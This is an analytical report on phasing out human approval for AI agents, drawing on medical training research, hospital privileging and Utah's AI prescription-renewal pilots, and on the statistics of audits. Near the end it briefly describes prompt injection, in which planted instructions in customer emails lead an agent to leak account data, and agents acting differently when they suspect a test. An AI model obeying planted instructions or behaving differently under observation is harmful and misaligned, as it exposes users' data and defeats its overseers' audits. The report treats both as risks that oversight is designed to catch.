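The largest recent test comes from Taiwan. In *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 ear, nose and throat residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Differences between residents explained only 26.9% of the variation in ratings. The largest part, 40.1%, came from the individual encounter and other factors the model couldn't separate, such as the patient, the resident's performance that day and measurement error.

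One rating is therefore weak evidence about a resident, but an average of many can be useful. Chen and colleagues scored the dependability of such averages from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the average reflected only the resident.

| Ratings | Raters | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Not stated | 0.65 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.80 |

The larger sets were also spread over more activities and workplaces. Using different raters matters because raters' general strictness and their particular views of individual residents together made up about 21% of the variation, and more ratings from the same person can't average that out. On these figures, a resident rated by only one person could never get a dependability score above 0.56.

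These scores describe a resident's readiness across the whole specialty, but a task-by-task system needs to measure readiness for each activity. The typical resident had 87 ratings spread over about 11 activities, so a committee deciding on one activity would have only about eight ratings to use. The study also never had several raters judge the same encounter, so it doesn't measure agreement between raters in the ordinary sense.

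Trainees and their supervisors often disagree about how much supervision the trainee needs. In *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment*, they gave the same score on a nine-point scale 32% of the time and were within one point of each other 66% of the time. On average, trainees rated themselves lower than their supervisors did.

A trainee's reputation may not strongly influence ratings. *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters* reports an experiment in which 57 assessors watched videos of a resident. Hearing beforehand that the resident had done well or badly had no significant overall effect on their ratings, but with only 19 assessors in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

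Slow promotion may also have little to do with the trainee. On the same Taiwanese platform, residents whose committees met less often had 59% lower odds of reaching the expected level, according to *Learning Analytics of a National Entrustable Professional Activities Platform*. This is only an association, but a company that reviews its agents' permissions once a year will probably keep some checkpoints after they stop being useful.

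### Whether ratings predict later performance

There is little evidence that ratings predict how doctors perform on their own. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,349 American doctors into their first year after training. It used their Milestones ratings, a related national scale of competence, from six months before they finished training. Doctors with higher communication ratings received the best possible overall score from 83.2% of patients, compared with 79.7% for doctors with lower ratings.

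The difference is small, and it concerns patient satisfaction rather than safety. Chen and colleagues describe the link between ratings and clinical outcomes as less clear, and cite a study of surgeons in which combined ratings didn't predict complications or deaths within 30 days of an operation. Even a good rating system might seem to predict outcomes poorly in such studies, because programmes hold back or help their worst trainees before they practise alone. A company that released only the agents that passed its promotion rule would have the same difficulty checking that rule.

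### Closer supervision and patient outcomes

A nine-month randomised trial in a large American teaching hospital tested whether closer supervision of trainees reduced medical errors on a general medical service. Each of 22 senior doctors spent one period joining the trainees' rounds for patients already admitted, and another available but not present. There were 91.1 errors per 1,000 patient-days with the senior doctor on the round and 107.6 without. The 15% difference was not statistically significant, so the trial did not establish a benefit, but it did not rule out a useful one either. All the senior doctors who answered a survey about rounds they had joined rated the care highly, compared with 80% for rounds they had not joined, so people may overestimate how much their own supervision achieves.

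The evidence from surgery is larger in scale but lacks random assignment. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026) covers 24,523 patients at 77 British hospitals. Residents operated on 3,056 of them with no consultant (a fully qualified specialist) in the operating theatre. Within four months, 11.5% of those patients had died, compared with 12.9% of patients whose resident had a consultant present. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was practically the same. Repeat operations were less common after unsupervised surgery, at 1.7% compared with 3.3%.

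Consultants probably stay for the harder cases, and the patients of unsupervised residents were healthier to begin with, so the results don't show that consultants make operations worse. They suggest that hospitals choose reasonably well which operations to leave to a resident. They don't show what would happen if residents did every operation alone. *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes of “Truly Autonomous” Senior Resident-Led with Consultant-Led Cardiac Surgery* supports the same conclusion, since 803 heart operations by senior residents turned out about as well as similar ones by consultants.

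Leaving trainees alone for too long may be harmful. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* compared patient outcomes at three Taiwanese hospitals by how long residents worked on a case independently. Patients did no worse when residents worked alone for 30 to 120 minutes than for less than 30. Beyond 120 minutes, patients were more likely to return to the emergency department. Some of that increase might be because the longer cases involved sicker or more puzzling patients, but the result fits the idea that a check can come later and still be useful.

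### Rules for doctors who have already qualified

Some supervision continues after training ends. American hospitals grant doctors privileges, which are permissions to provide particular treatments there. The Joint Commission, which accredits many of these hospitals, requires two kinds of evaluation.

The first is for privileges that are new or in doubt. Under Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, a hospital must evaluate a doctor for a period whenever it grants a new privilege, even if the doctor has used the same privilege elsewhere for years. It can also evaluate a doctor with existing privileges when someone questions whether that doctor is safe. Joint Commission's *Standards BoosterPak for Focused Professional Practice Evaluation/Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE/OPPE)* (2013) lets hospitals set the period by time or by number of procedures,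 and vary it with the doctor's documented experience. Setting it by number is much better for a rare procedure, since three months might go by without one. Evaluators can watch the doctor, read patient records, use simulation or talk to colleagues.

The second kind continues for as long as the doctor has the privilege. The Joint Commission (2023) standard requires each department to decide what data to collect, and the hospital to use the results to decide whether to continue, limit or revoke the privilege. The Joint Commission's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)* allows a hospital with few local cases to add data from another hospital, but not to use it in place of its own.

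Hospitals often struggle with ongoing evaluation. Of the eight leading problems with medical staff standards in the Joint Commission's 2025 surveys, three concern ongoing evaluation: having a process, collecting the data and using it (Joint Commission, 2026). A company that replaces approval with a sampled audit should expect the same temptation to let the audit lapse once nothing seems wrong.

### Proposals to train and license AI like a doctor

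Several groups want to apply these methods to AI. Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose an entrustment scale for AI tools in health education, such as software that screens medical school applications. They would judge a tool on its ability, integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (fit with ethical principles). For an agent that takes actions, ten Cate's criterion of humility is probably more useful than benevolence, because a company can test whether the agent stops and asks.

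*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work by sorting AI tasks into six levels, ordered by how much damage an unreviewed error could do. Level 0 covers tasks that nobody should hand over to AI, such as unreviewed grading. Level 1 is clerical help, and level 5 is advice on serious decisions about students. An AI working at level 5 needs more oversight, whereas a trainee who reaches level 5 needs the least. Because the scale sorts tasks by risk, a company would still need a separate rule for relaxing supervision within each task.

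In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) suggest licensing AI to treat patients, much as states license clinicians. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the AI would first pass technical exams and then complete a supervised "residency" at accredited centres. Its licence would specify which functions it could perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would then grant local privileges, monitor results and switch the model off if it fell below the hospital's thresholds.

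Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a similar proposal in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes an AI that provides primary care at a rural clinic. It would have to match or beat the median score of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. Clinicians would then review its cases until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. Its first licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe alone, and the licence would need renewal every year or two.

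In this plan, the exam is weaker evidence than the supervised period. A person who passes has also spent years with patients, so their score is also a sign of skills the exam doesn't test. Patil and colleagues point out that a model can pass and still mishandle local protocols or an ambiguous history. Even in the supervised period, 1,000 reviewed cases without a serious error would be consistent with a serious error rate of up to 0.3%.

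Utah's Office of AI Policy has also considered the idea. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the state's medical board, outlines four possible long-term models, one of which includes a "digital residency" under state monitoring. The residency would come after training that the US Food and Drug Administration evaluates and before continuing enforcement by the state's licensing division. The slides don't specify the number of cases or the criteria for passing.

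The Utah Medical Board discussed these models in June 2026 (Utah Medical Board, 2026). A representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards said the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool that assists clinicians, and that it had written no guidance for autonomous use. One board member complained that the discussion had started with how to do this instead of whether to do it. Bressman, who wants AI to be licensed, is also wary of Utah's prescription pilot, calling it "a flawed regulatory playbook" in the title of *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026).

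### What carries over to agents

Supporters of staged removal already apply task-by-task trust to agents. The written limits that hospitals put on each permission transfer just as easily.

Using several assessors also works for agents, and it is much quicker. Six people can each review five of an agent's cases in one afternoon, while a resident may need months to collect 30 ratings. Thirty good ratings can give a dependable average and show that an agent is generally competent, but they may include no example of an error that it makes once in 200 cases.

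The requirement to ask for help is the most valuable thing to borrow from medicine. Suppose a company gives an agent 100 cases that it should refer to a person, mixed with 100 that it should handle alone. An agent that refers 95 of the first group and only five of the second is a reasonable candidate for level 3. An agent that refers only 60 of the first group should stay at level 2, even if it does the rest of its work well, because at level 3 nobody would be watching the 40 cases it failed to refer.

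### Where an agent differs from a trainee

Hospitals accept some risk from trainees because there is no other way to produce specialists. Ten Cate and colleagues warn that doctors who never practise with some autonomy during training may endanger patients afterwards. An AI agent doesn't need to work unsupervised to improve. Patil and colleagues note that it doesn't learn even from a supervisor's correction unless somebody uses the correction to change it. A company therefore can't count training as a benefit of removing a checkpoint, and has to justify the removal by what it saves now.

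A developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, whereas a trainee remains the same person. Hospital rules for experienced newcomers therefore fit a model change better than the rules for students. A new version is like a surgeon who arrives with excellent references from another hospital. The references can shorten the period of focused evaluation but can't replace it.

Mistakes also spread differently among copies of an agent than among trainees. Suppose 500 clinics each have their own trainee, and each trainee has a 1% chance of dangerously misunderstanding a drug. About five clinics would be affected. If all 500 clinics instead use copies of one agent with the same 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that none is affected and a 1% chance that all of them are. The average is the same, but the worst case with copies affects 100 times as many clinics as trainees' mistakes usually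 would. Once someone notices the mistake, one correction can fix every copy, so it makes sense to release a new version to a few clinics first.

Finally, defenders of human approval point out that an agent has no licence or career to lose. In a letter about Utah's pilot, Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that no software holds a medical licence or has professional duties, and that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent responsibility. Suspending an AI's licence would protect patients from further errors, but any deterrent has to work on the people who build or use it. Under Bressman and colleagues' plan, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable while the AI's licence is restricted, and liability would shift to the developer as the AI's autonomy increases. A company that buys an agent can settle who is liable in its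 contract before it removes the checkpoint.

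## A regulated trial: AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing the staged removal of doctors' approval on real patients. Since December 2025, the state's Office of AI Policy has let an AI system made by the company Doctronic process prescription renewal requests. The state announced the launch in January 2026 (Deseret News, 2026). A published agreement sets out when doctors can stop approving each renewal. As of December 2026, no company was publicly known to have reached that point, so the trial has so far produced evidence for deciding whether to remove the checkpoint, but none on how well the system works without it.

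### What the system can renew

Doctronic's system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) bars the system from starting a new drug, changing a treatment plan or renewing controlled substances. It allows the system to renew 192 listed drugs, for conditions such as asthma, high blood pressure and depression. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

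The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system compares the prescription with Surescripts records of what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent changes in health and whether the drug is working. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system can approve it and send it to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Patients pay $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now* by the law firm Dinsmore.

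The system must refer a case to a doctor if any of these apply:

- The case is complex or falls outside the guidelines.
- The information conflicts, for example because Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose.
- The patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing complications.
- The patient or the pharmacist asks for a doctor.

Pharmacists could therefore still stop a bad renewal once a doctor's approval was no longer required. But Doctronic's own proposal describes pharmacists as overburdened, and they would see only the finished prescription.

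The agreement also affects who is accountable for mistakes. The state has promised not to discipline a doctor who relies on the system, has no contact with the patient and is involved only as the named prescriber. Being named on a renewal therefore doesn't necessarily put a doctor's licence at risk. Patients can still sue, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI.

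### From approval to audit

Doctronic's agreement has three phases. Legion Health's later agreement with the state follows a similar plan for a much narrower group of drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce summarises Legion's terms and compares the two pilots.

| | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 192 common drugs | Psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as antidepressants |
| Phase one: a doctor approves each renewal first | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
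| Agreement needed to pass phase one | No number | More than 98% |
| Phase two: a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Agreement needed to pass phase two | No number | More than 99% |
| Phase three: sampled audit | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

Legion's system can't renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must refer patients to a clinician if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts, severe side effects or signs of mania.

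Published accounts of Doctronic's phases differ from the signed agreement. Dinsmore describes phase one as 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by review of a sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a 10% sample for phase two. The agreement requires approval for 250 patients in total, then retrospective review of every renewal for the next 1,000. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the 10% figure may reflect a later change.

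The difference matters because the agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes. Reviewing 250 renewals in each would mean 2,250 approvals before the checkpoint was removed. With 250 patients in total, some classes may get almost no testing. Five of the 192 drugs prevent blood clots, and mistakes with them can cause serious bleeding. If requests were spread evenly across the drugs, only six or seven of the first 250 patients would be taking one of these. Even if all of those renewals went well, the true failure rate for that class could plausibly be above a third.

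### What Legion's pass marks can detect

To get above 98% in 250 requests, Legion's system needs at least 246 agreements, so it can have at most four disagreements. In the next 1,000 requests, it can have at most nine. The chance of passing depends on how often doctors would agree with the system in the long run:

| Long-run agreement | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
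|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | Almost none |
| 97% | 13% | Almost none |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

A system with 97% agreement has about a 13% chance of getting through phase one by luck. Phase two would almost certainly expose it, but by then the system would be sending renewals to pharmacies before a doctor had seen them. Doctors would have questioned about 30 of the 1,000 renewals in phase two. Phase two works well as a test, provided doctors review the renewals soon enough to reach the patient before a wrong one does harm.

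The pass marks also give every disagreement the same weight. The AI would pass with four dangerous renewals in the first 250, but fail with five disputes over whether a patient needed a routine blood test. A better rule would add a separate limit for serious errors, probably zero in phase one. Meeting that limit still wouldn't prove that serious errors are very rare, because even if all 1,250 requests in the first two phases went through without one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.24%.

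Doctronic's agreement has no numerical pass mark. It requires the company to report how often the system approves requests, how often doctors agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The pharmacy figure measures whether the software works, and the approval rate could rise because the system had become less careful. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two.

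Without a numerical threshold, officials can consider how serious mistakes are, which Legion's thresholds don't account for. But they can also decide what counts as safe after seeing the results. They could avoid this by publishing the standard for phase two before the phase-one results are complete.

### The first five months

Utah published Doctronic's first five months of results in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

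A second doctor reviewed the cases that the first had questioned. The figure rose to 97% when renewals counted as appropriate if either doctor accepted them. Doctors judged 31% of the system's clinical referrals overly cautious.

For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out roughly as follows, if all the referrals were clinical:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
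| System recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| System recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| System referred the case, doctor agreed with the referral | 193 |
| System referred the case, doctor found this overcautious | 87 |

These figures also roughly show how often the system refers cases when it should, which hospitals want to know about a trainee before letting them work alone. If the first doctor was always right, 258 of the 1,000 cases needed a doctor's attention, and the system referred 193 of them, or 75%. If only the 22 cases that both doctors questioned were real misses, it referred 90%. Without the checkpoint, 22 to 65 of every 1,000 patients would have received a renewal that a doctor wanted to look into further. Most of those renewals may have been harmless, but a 75% referral rate would be low for a trainee working without a supervisor in the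 room.

Reducing overcaution could make this worse. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the system could approve exactly the 87 overcautious referrals, about 12% more patients would get a renewal without a doctor. In practice, a less cautious system would probably also approve some of the 193 cases that did need a doctor. The office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and wasn't rushing to reduce it. If Doctronic retunes the system, the earlier results will be from a more cautious version than the one patients are using.

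### Two chances to be right

The 97% figure overstates the system's accuracy. The second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the system, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. No second doctor reviewed the 655 renewals that the first had accepted, though one might have questioned some of them.

If each doctor questioned a random 9% of renewals, regardless of quality, at least one of two doctors would accept 99.2% of them, while both would accept only 83%. The same system could get either score, depending on which rule the company used. The 91% figure is more useful because every recommended renewal had one chance to pass.

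In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two competent doctors disagree about 9% of renewals, the AI can't always agree with both, and 91% may be as much as anyone could expect. By the same reasoning, if doctors reviewing psychiatric renewals agreed with each other only 91% of the time, even an excellent doctor would almost certainly fail Legion's first test. Legion's cases may be more straightforward, but the state should measure how often its reviewers agree with each other before treating 98% as a realistic standard.

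However, mistakes can differ in seriousness even when disagreement rates are the same. Two doctors might disagree about whether a blood test from last year is recent enough, while the system might overlook a dangerous combination of drugs. Doctronic rates the risk in each disagreement. After about three months, all the reported cases ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. These ratings are reassuring about the disagreements, but they can't cover errors that the reviewer missed.

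Reviewers could miss errors because they worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient had recently developed kidney disease and the system never asked about it, both the system and the doctor might approve the renewal, and the case would count as an agreement. The reviewers questioned 9% of the recommendations, but it is unknown what share of dangerous renewals they caught.

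The state could find out by sending in test patients, much as medical schools hire actors to play patients. Some would have a reason to stop the renewal, such as a new pregnancy or a recent change of dose. The test would measure whether the system asks the right questions and whether the reviewer notices when it doesn't. An outside team has already attacked the system and found potential weaknesses, but that work concerned deliberate misuse, which is a less common problem than patients forgetting to mention something.

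The evidence that supported the launch has a similar limitation. Doctronic gave the state a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The right decision on renewing a long-term prescription often depends on what has happened since the last appointment, so the study is better evidence of general medical competence than of fitness for this task.

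### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. Its members argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision. A doctor may need to change the dose, check for new interactions or stop a drug that no longer helps, and a patient who keeps renewing without an assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

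The state refused the next day. Officials said that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal in phase one, so patients were receiving the normal standard of care. They added that practising doctors had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting, and they invited board members to review the data.

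The state's answer is fairly strong on the immediate risk. If a doctor really examines the renewal, the patient isn't much worse off for an AI having prepared it. But the answer doesn't address the board's main objection, which is about later phases, when patients would receive drugs before any doctor had considered their case. The American College of Physicians raised the same concern in a letter and argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe for independent use. Officials and the board have since set up a joint working group.

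Keeping approval can also harm patients, which the board's letter doesn't weigh. People who run out of a blood pressure drug and can't get an appointment may stop taking it. The Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Only some of those people stop because they can't get a renewal, and the pilot hasn't yet shown that it helps them. The office said in the spring that it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. That order protects patients, but officials will have to decide on phase two without knowing how much good it would do.

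### Mello's assessment and the state's changes

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, assessed the pilot in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises the article. Mello regarded the doctors' review of the first 250 patients and the referral rules as meaningful safeguards. But there was little evidence from before the launch, and no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own results. Doctronic's terms of service also disclaimed liability for errors.

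Mello raised another problem that agreement rates can't measure. Doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in, and they may find something unrelated during the visit. A system could decide every renewal correctly and still reduce these visits. The Utah agreement limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician, which should preserve some of them.

The state has since acted on several of these criticisms. It published the five-month results, started an independent evaluation, and now lists Mello among its healthcare AI advisers. The evaluation would be most useful if it included a blind second review of renewals that Doctronic's doctors had accepted. Checking only that Doctronic reported its numbers correctly would not reveal the doctors' mistakes.

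In its May memorandum, the office also proposed stricter terms:

- **Liability.** Doctronic would delete the clause saying that it can't be held liable for malpractice. A cap on damages, set at $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater, would no longer apply to renewals.
- **Heart rhythm drugs.** Flecainide would come off the list, along with any similar drugs.
- **Blood thinners.** The system would ask about bleeding, recent surgery and interacting drugs before each renewal of three named drugs, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. The patient would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days.
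- **Steroids.** The system could no longer renew short courses by itself, and long-term users of prednisone would need regular appointments.

The state later told the board that it had removed one drug, updated the liability terms and clarified the process for certain other drugs. With these changes, an excellent record on allergy tablets would no longer help the system renew a blood thinner without extra checks.

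Access to medical records was harder to settle. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but not their kidney function or a specialist's recent advice. The office considered requiring Doctronic either to obtain the patient's records or to give the patient a free video appointment. It recommended a weaker rule under which Doctronic must offer both but can renew the prescription if the patient declines, as long as it documents the reason.

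The office gave two main arguments for the weaker rule. One was that many ordinary renewals also happen without full records, since busy clinics approve them from a queue and Utah pharmacists can supply 30 days of many drugs in an emergency without asking the prescriber. Anthropic similarly compared auto mode with the average user instead of a careful one. The comparison with ordinary renewals is fair, but the office conceded that missing records matter most for long-term conditions, which are the ones Doctronic treats.

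The other argument was that the list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most. This is less convincing, because the list includes metformin and statins, which the memorandum gives as examples of drugs that call for recent laboratory results. The office also worried about the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider, but under the stricter rule those patients could still have used the service after a free video appointment. A company facing a similar choice could apply the stricter rule only to the drugs that need monitoring.

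### The position in December 2026

Seven months after the partnership was announced, Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one. Neither Doctronic nor Legion is publicly known to have left phase one since. That phase requires approval for only 250 patients, so either few people have used Doctronic's service or the state has kept the checkpoint longer than the agreement requires. The agreement's 12-month term ended in late October unless the state granted the one permitted extension.

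Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, said many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. This may mean they like the service, but renewals for the same patient aren't independent cases, so the number of renewals overstates the amount of evidence.

Suppose Doctronic reaches phase three and handles 1,000 renewals a month, one of them dangerous. The 5–10% audit would include a dangerous renewal only about once every 10 to 20 months. Reviewing every blood thinner renewal and a small share of the rest would probably be a better use of the same doctors' time.

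The state approved three more pilots in the autumn. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the most ambitious, in which an app from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a sample each week. The other two pilots, August AI's prescription renewals and Expect Fitness's exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by early October.

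A first prescription is harder than a renewal because no doctor has diagnosed the patient and chosen a drug, but Nolla's pilot has a shorter approval phase than Doctronic's. The low stakes partly justify this, since the app treats only adults, offers only creams and other topical treatments, and excludes severe acne. It also chooses from treatment plans that doctors have approved in advance. Daily review suits these drugs because a patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it the next day. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. That is below Legion's 98% standard, but disagreements over acne creams are likely to matter less.

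Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration, and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe at all. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal programme, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The agency could still intervene, and a company that had dismissed its reviewing doctors would then have to find new ones quickly.

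Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state announced the new pilots together with outside evaluators. The state will need these evaluators because it has also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Officials who have to judge dozens of pilots could end up approving them too quickly, as tired developers do with commands.

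## When a removed checkpoint should be put back

A company has good reason to put a removed approval checkpoint back if the agent's track record no longer applies, perhaps because a new model has replaced the old one, or if the agent's results get worse. An outdated track record is the better trigger because the company can act before any harm occurs. By the time results have visibly worsened, some harmful actions have already taken effect.

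### Changes that make a record out of date

A track record covers one agent doing one kind of work under certain conditions. Hsu and colleagues describe a standard profile that states what a bank's agent may do, and they list changes that would normally void it. These changes include a new area of work, a more consequential kind of action, wider access, the loss of an important control, and any change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter behaviour the bank has tested. The profile also has an expiry date. In a stricter version, it would lapse after a set number of days unless someone renewed it, which would force the bank to look for changes that nobody had reported.

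An agent's setup can change without the company deciding to change it, because a supplier can update the model and whoever runs an outside tool can rewrite the description the agent reads to decide how to use it. The company should save the exact model version, instructions, tools and permissions the agent had when it built its track record, and have software compare them every day with what is running. If they differ and nobody has cleared the change, the software can restore the approval checkpoint, much as Weber and Taneja's system demotes a skill automatically.

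A change in the mix of tasks is easier to miss, because the agent itself stays the same. A shop that expands abroad can count unusual refunds each day to spot the change without waiting for a mistake. It can then restore human approval for only those refunds, while the agent keeps handling the routine ones.

Hostile input can also make a clean record irrelevant. According to Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, serious harm usually requires three things together: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send information out or change something. Suppose an agent reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and drafts replies for staff to send. If the company then lets the agent send the replies itself, the agent has all three, and its old record contains no case in which a planted instruction could have leaked account information.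 Podala Narasimha would require human approval wherever all three are present, so it is sensible to put the checkpoint back when an agent gains the third. The paper doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

A record also loses much of its value if the agent seems to behave differently when it suspects a test, because audits and planted cases may then reveal little about its ordinary work.

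### Full requalification or a partial check

If every change restarted the whole rollout, a company could almost never remove a checkpoint, so it needs a rule for which changes matter. AWS's *Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes into three tiers. Minor wording changes need only automated tests. New tools and restructured instructions also need review by a colleague. New models, new categories of tool, greater autonomy and changes to the agent's guardrails need both of these checks plus sign-off from a technical lead and a business owner.

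This is a good start, but the sign-off covers only the change, not the agent's later actions. The company still has to decide whether the agent should go back to asking permission while it builds a new record. AWS puts most new tools in its middle tier, while Hsu and colleagues seem to disagree, treating new access as grounds for voiding the profile. The decision should probably rest on what the tool can do. A tool that looks up delivery dates needs far less scrutiny than one that changes bank details.

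The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more exact rule for medical devices that use AI. A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission, which is awkward for makers who want to keep retraining their models. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes how a maker can get specific changes authorised in advance. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the maker will carry out and test each one, sets the pass marks beforehand, and assesses the benefits and risks. FDA's 2025 version keeps these elements. A listed change needs no new submission if the maker follows the agreed method.

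The 2024 text illustrates the rule with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining reduces false alarms, and sensitivity stays within the agreed margin | The retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, and the maker wants to advertise this |
| Skin lesion software | Use on two more smartphones that meet the plan's camera requirements | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients instead of clinicians |
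| Ventilator software | Retraining for one group of patients, tested as agreed | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The patient monitor improved, but its maker still needs a new submission because the agreed tests didn't cover prediction. A company could easily do the opposite with an agent and let a more capable model do more based on the old model's record. In the ventilator example, if the new version can't complete the agreed test, the maker can't substitute a different test and proceed. Changes to the plan itself generally need FDA review too.

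A shop could write a similar plan for its refund agent. The plan might allow a new release of the same model if it passes 500 saved cases, including every case the agent has previously got wrong, and refers at least 95 of 100 difficult cases to a person.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New wording in the message that confirms a refund | Automated tests only |
| New release of the model, which passes the agreed tests | Partial check: staff review every refund the next morning for a week |
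| New release, but the shop skips 40 tests that no longer run | Approval returns until the release passes a complete set |
| Limit per refund rises from $50 to $500 | Full requalification above $50; smaller refunds continue |
| Agent gains permission to change customers' bank details | Full requalification for that action |
| Shop discovers that the payment system never enforced the daily cap | Approval returns immediately |

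The partial check for a new model is the most debatable row, because AWS and Hsu and colleagues both treat model changes as serious. The FDA's approach was designed for devices that mostly do one measurable thing, whereas a new language model can behave differently in ways that none of the 500 cases would reveal. For refunds of up to $50 with a working daily cap, the shop can wait until the next morning to discover a problem. An agent that deletes customer records should go back to needing approval when its model changes.

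### How quickly an audit detects worse results

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month without approval, and an auditor checks 500 of them at random. The company restores the checkpoint if the auditor finds three or more harmful actions in a month. Normally, 0.1% of the agent's actions are harmful.

| Harm rate | Harmful actions a month | Average number in the audit | Chance of an alarm that month |
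|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 0.3% | 30 | 1.5 | 19% |
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 88% |

The rule would probably detect a rise to 1% in the first month, and it gives a false alarm only about once in six years. But by the end of that month, about 100 harmful actions have happened, and the auditor has seen only about five of them. Restoring approval does nothing about the other 95, so the company also has to search the month's unaudited actions for damage it can still repair.

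The chance of an alarm also depends on how many harmful actions the human auditor catches. If the auditor notices only half of those in the sample, a rise to 1% sets off the alarm in 46% of months instead of 88%. The auditor has more time per action than someone approving requests all day, but the company should still plant mistakes in the audit sample to measure what share the auditor catches.

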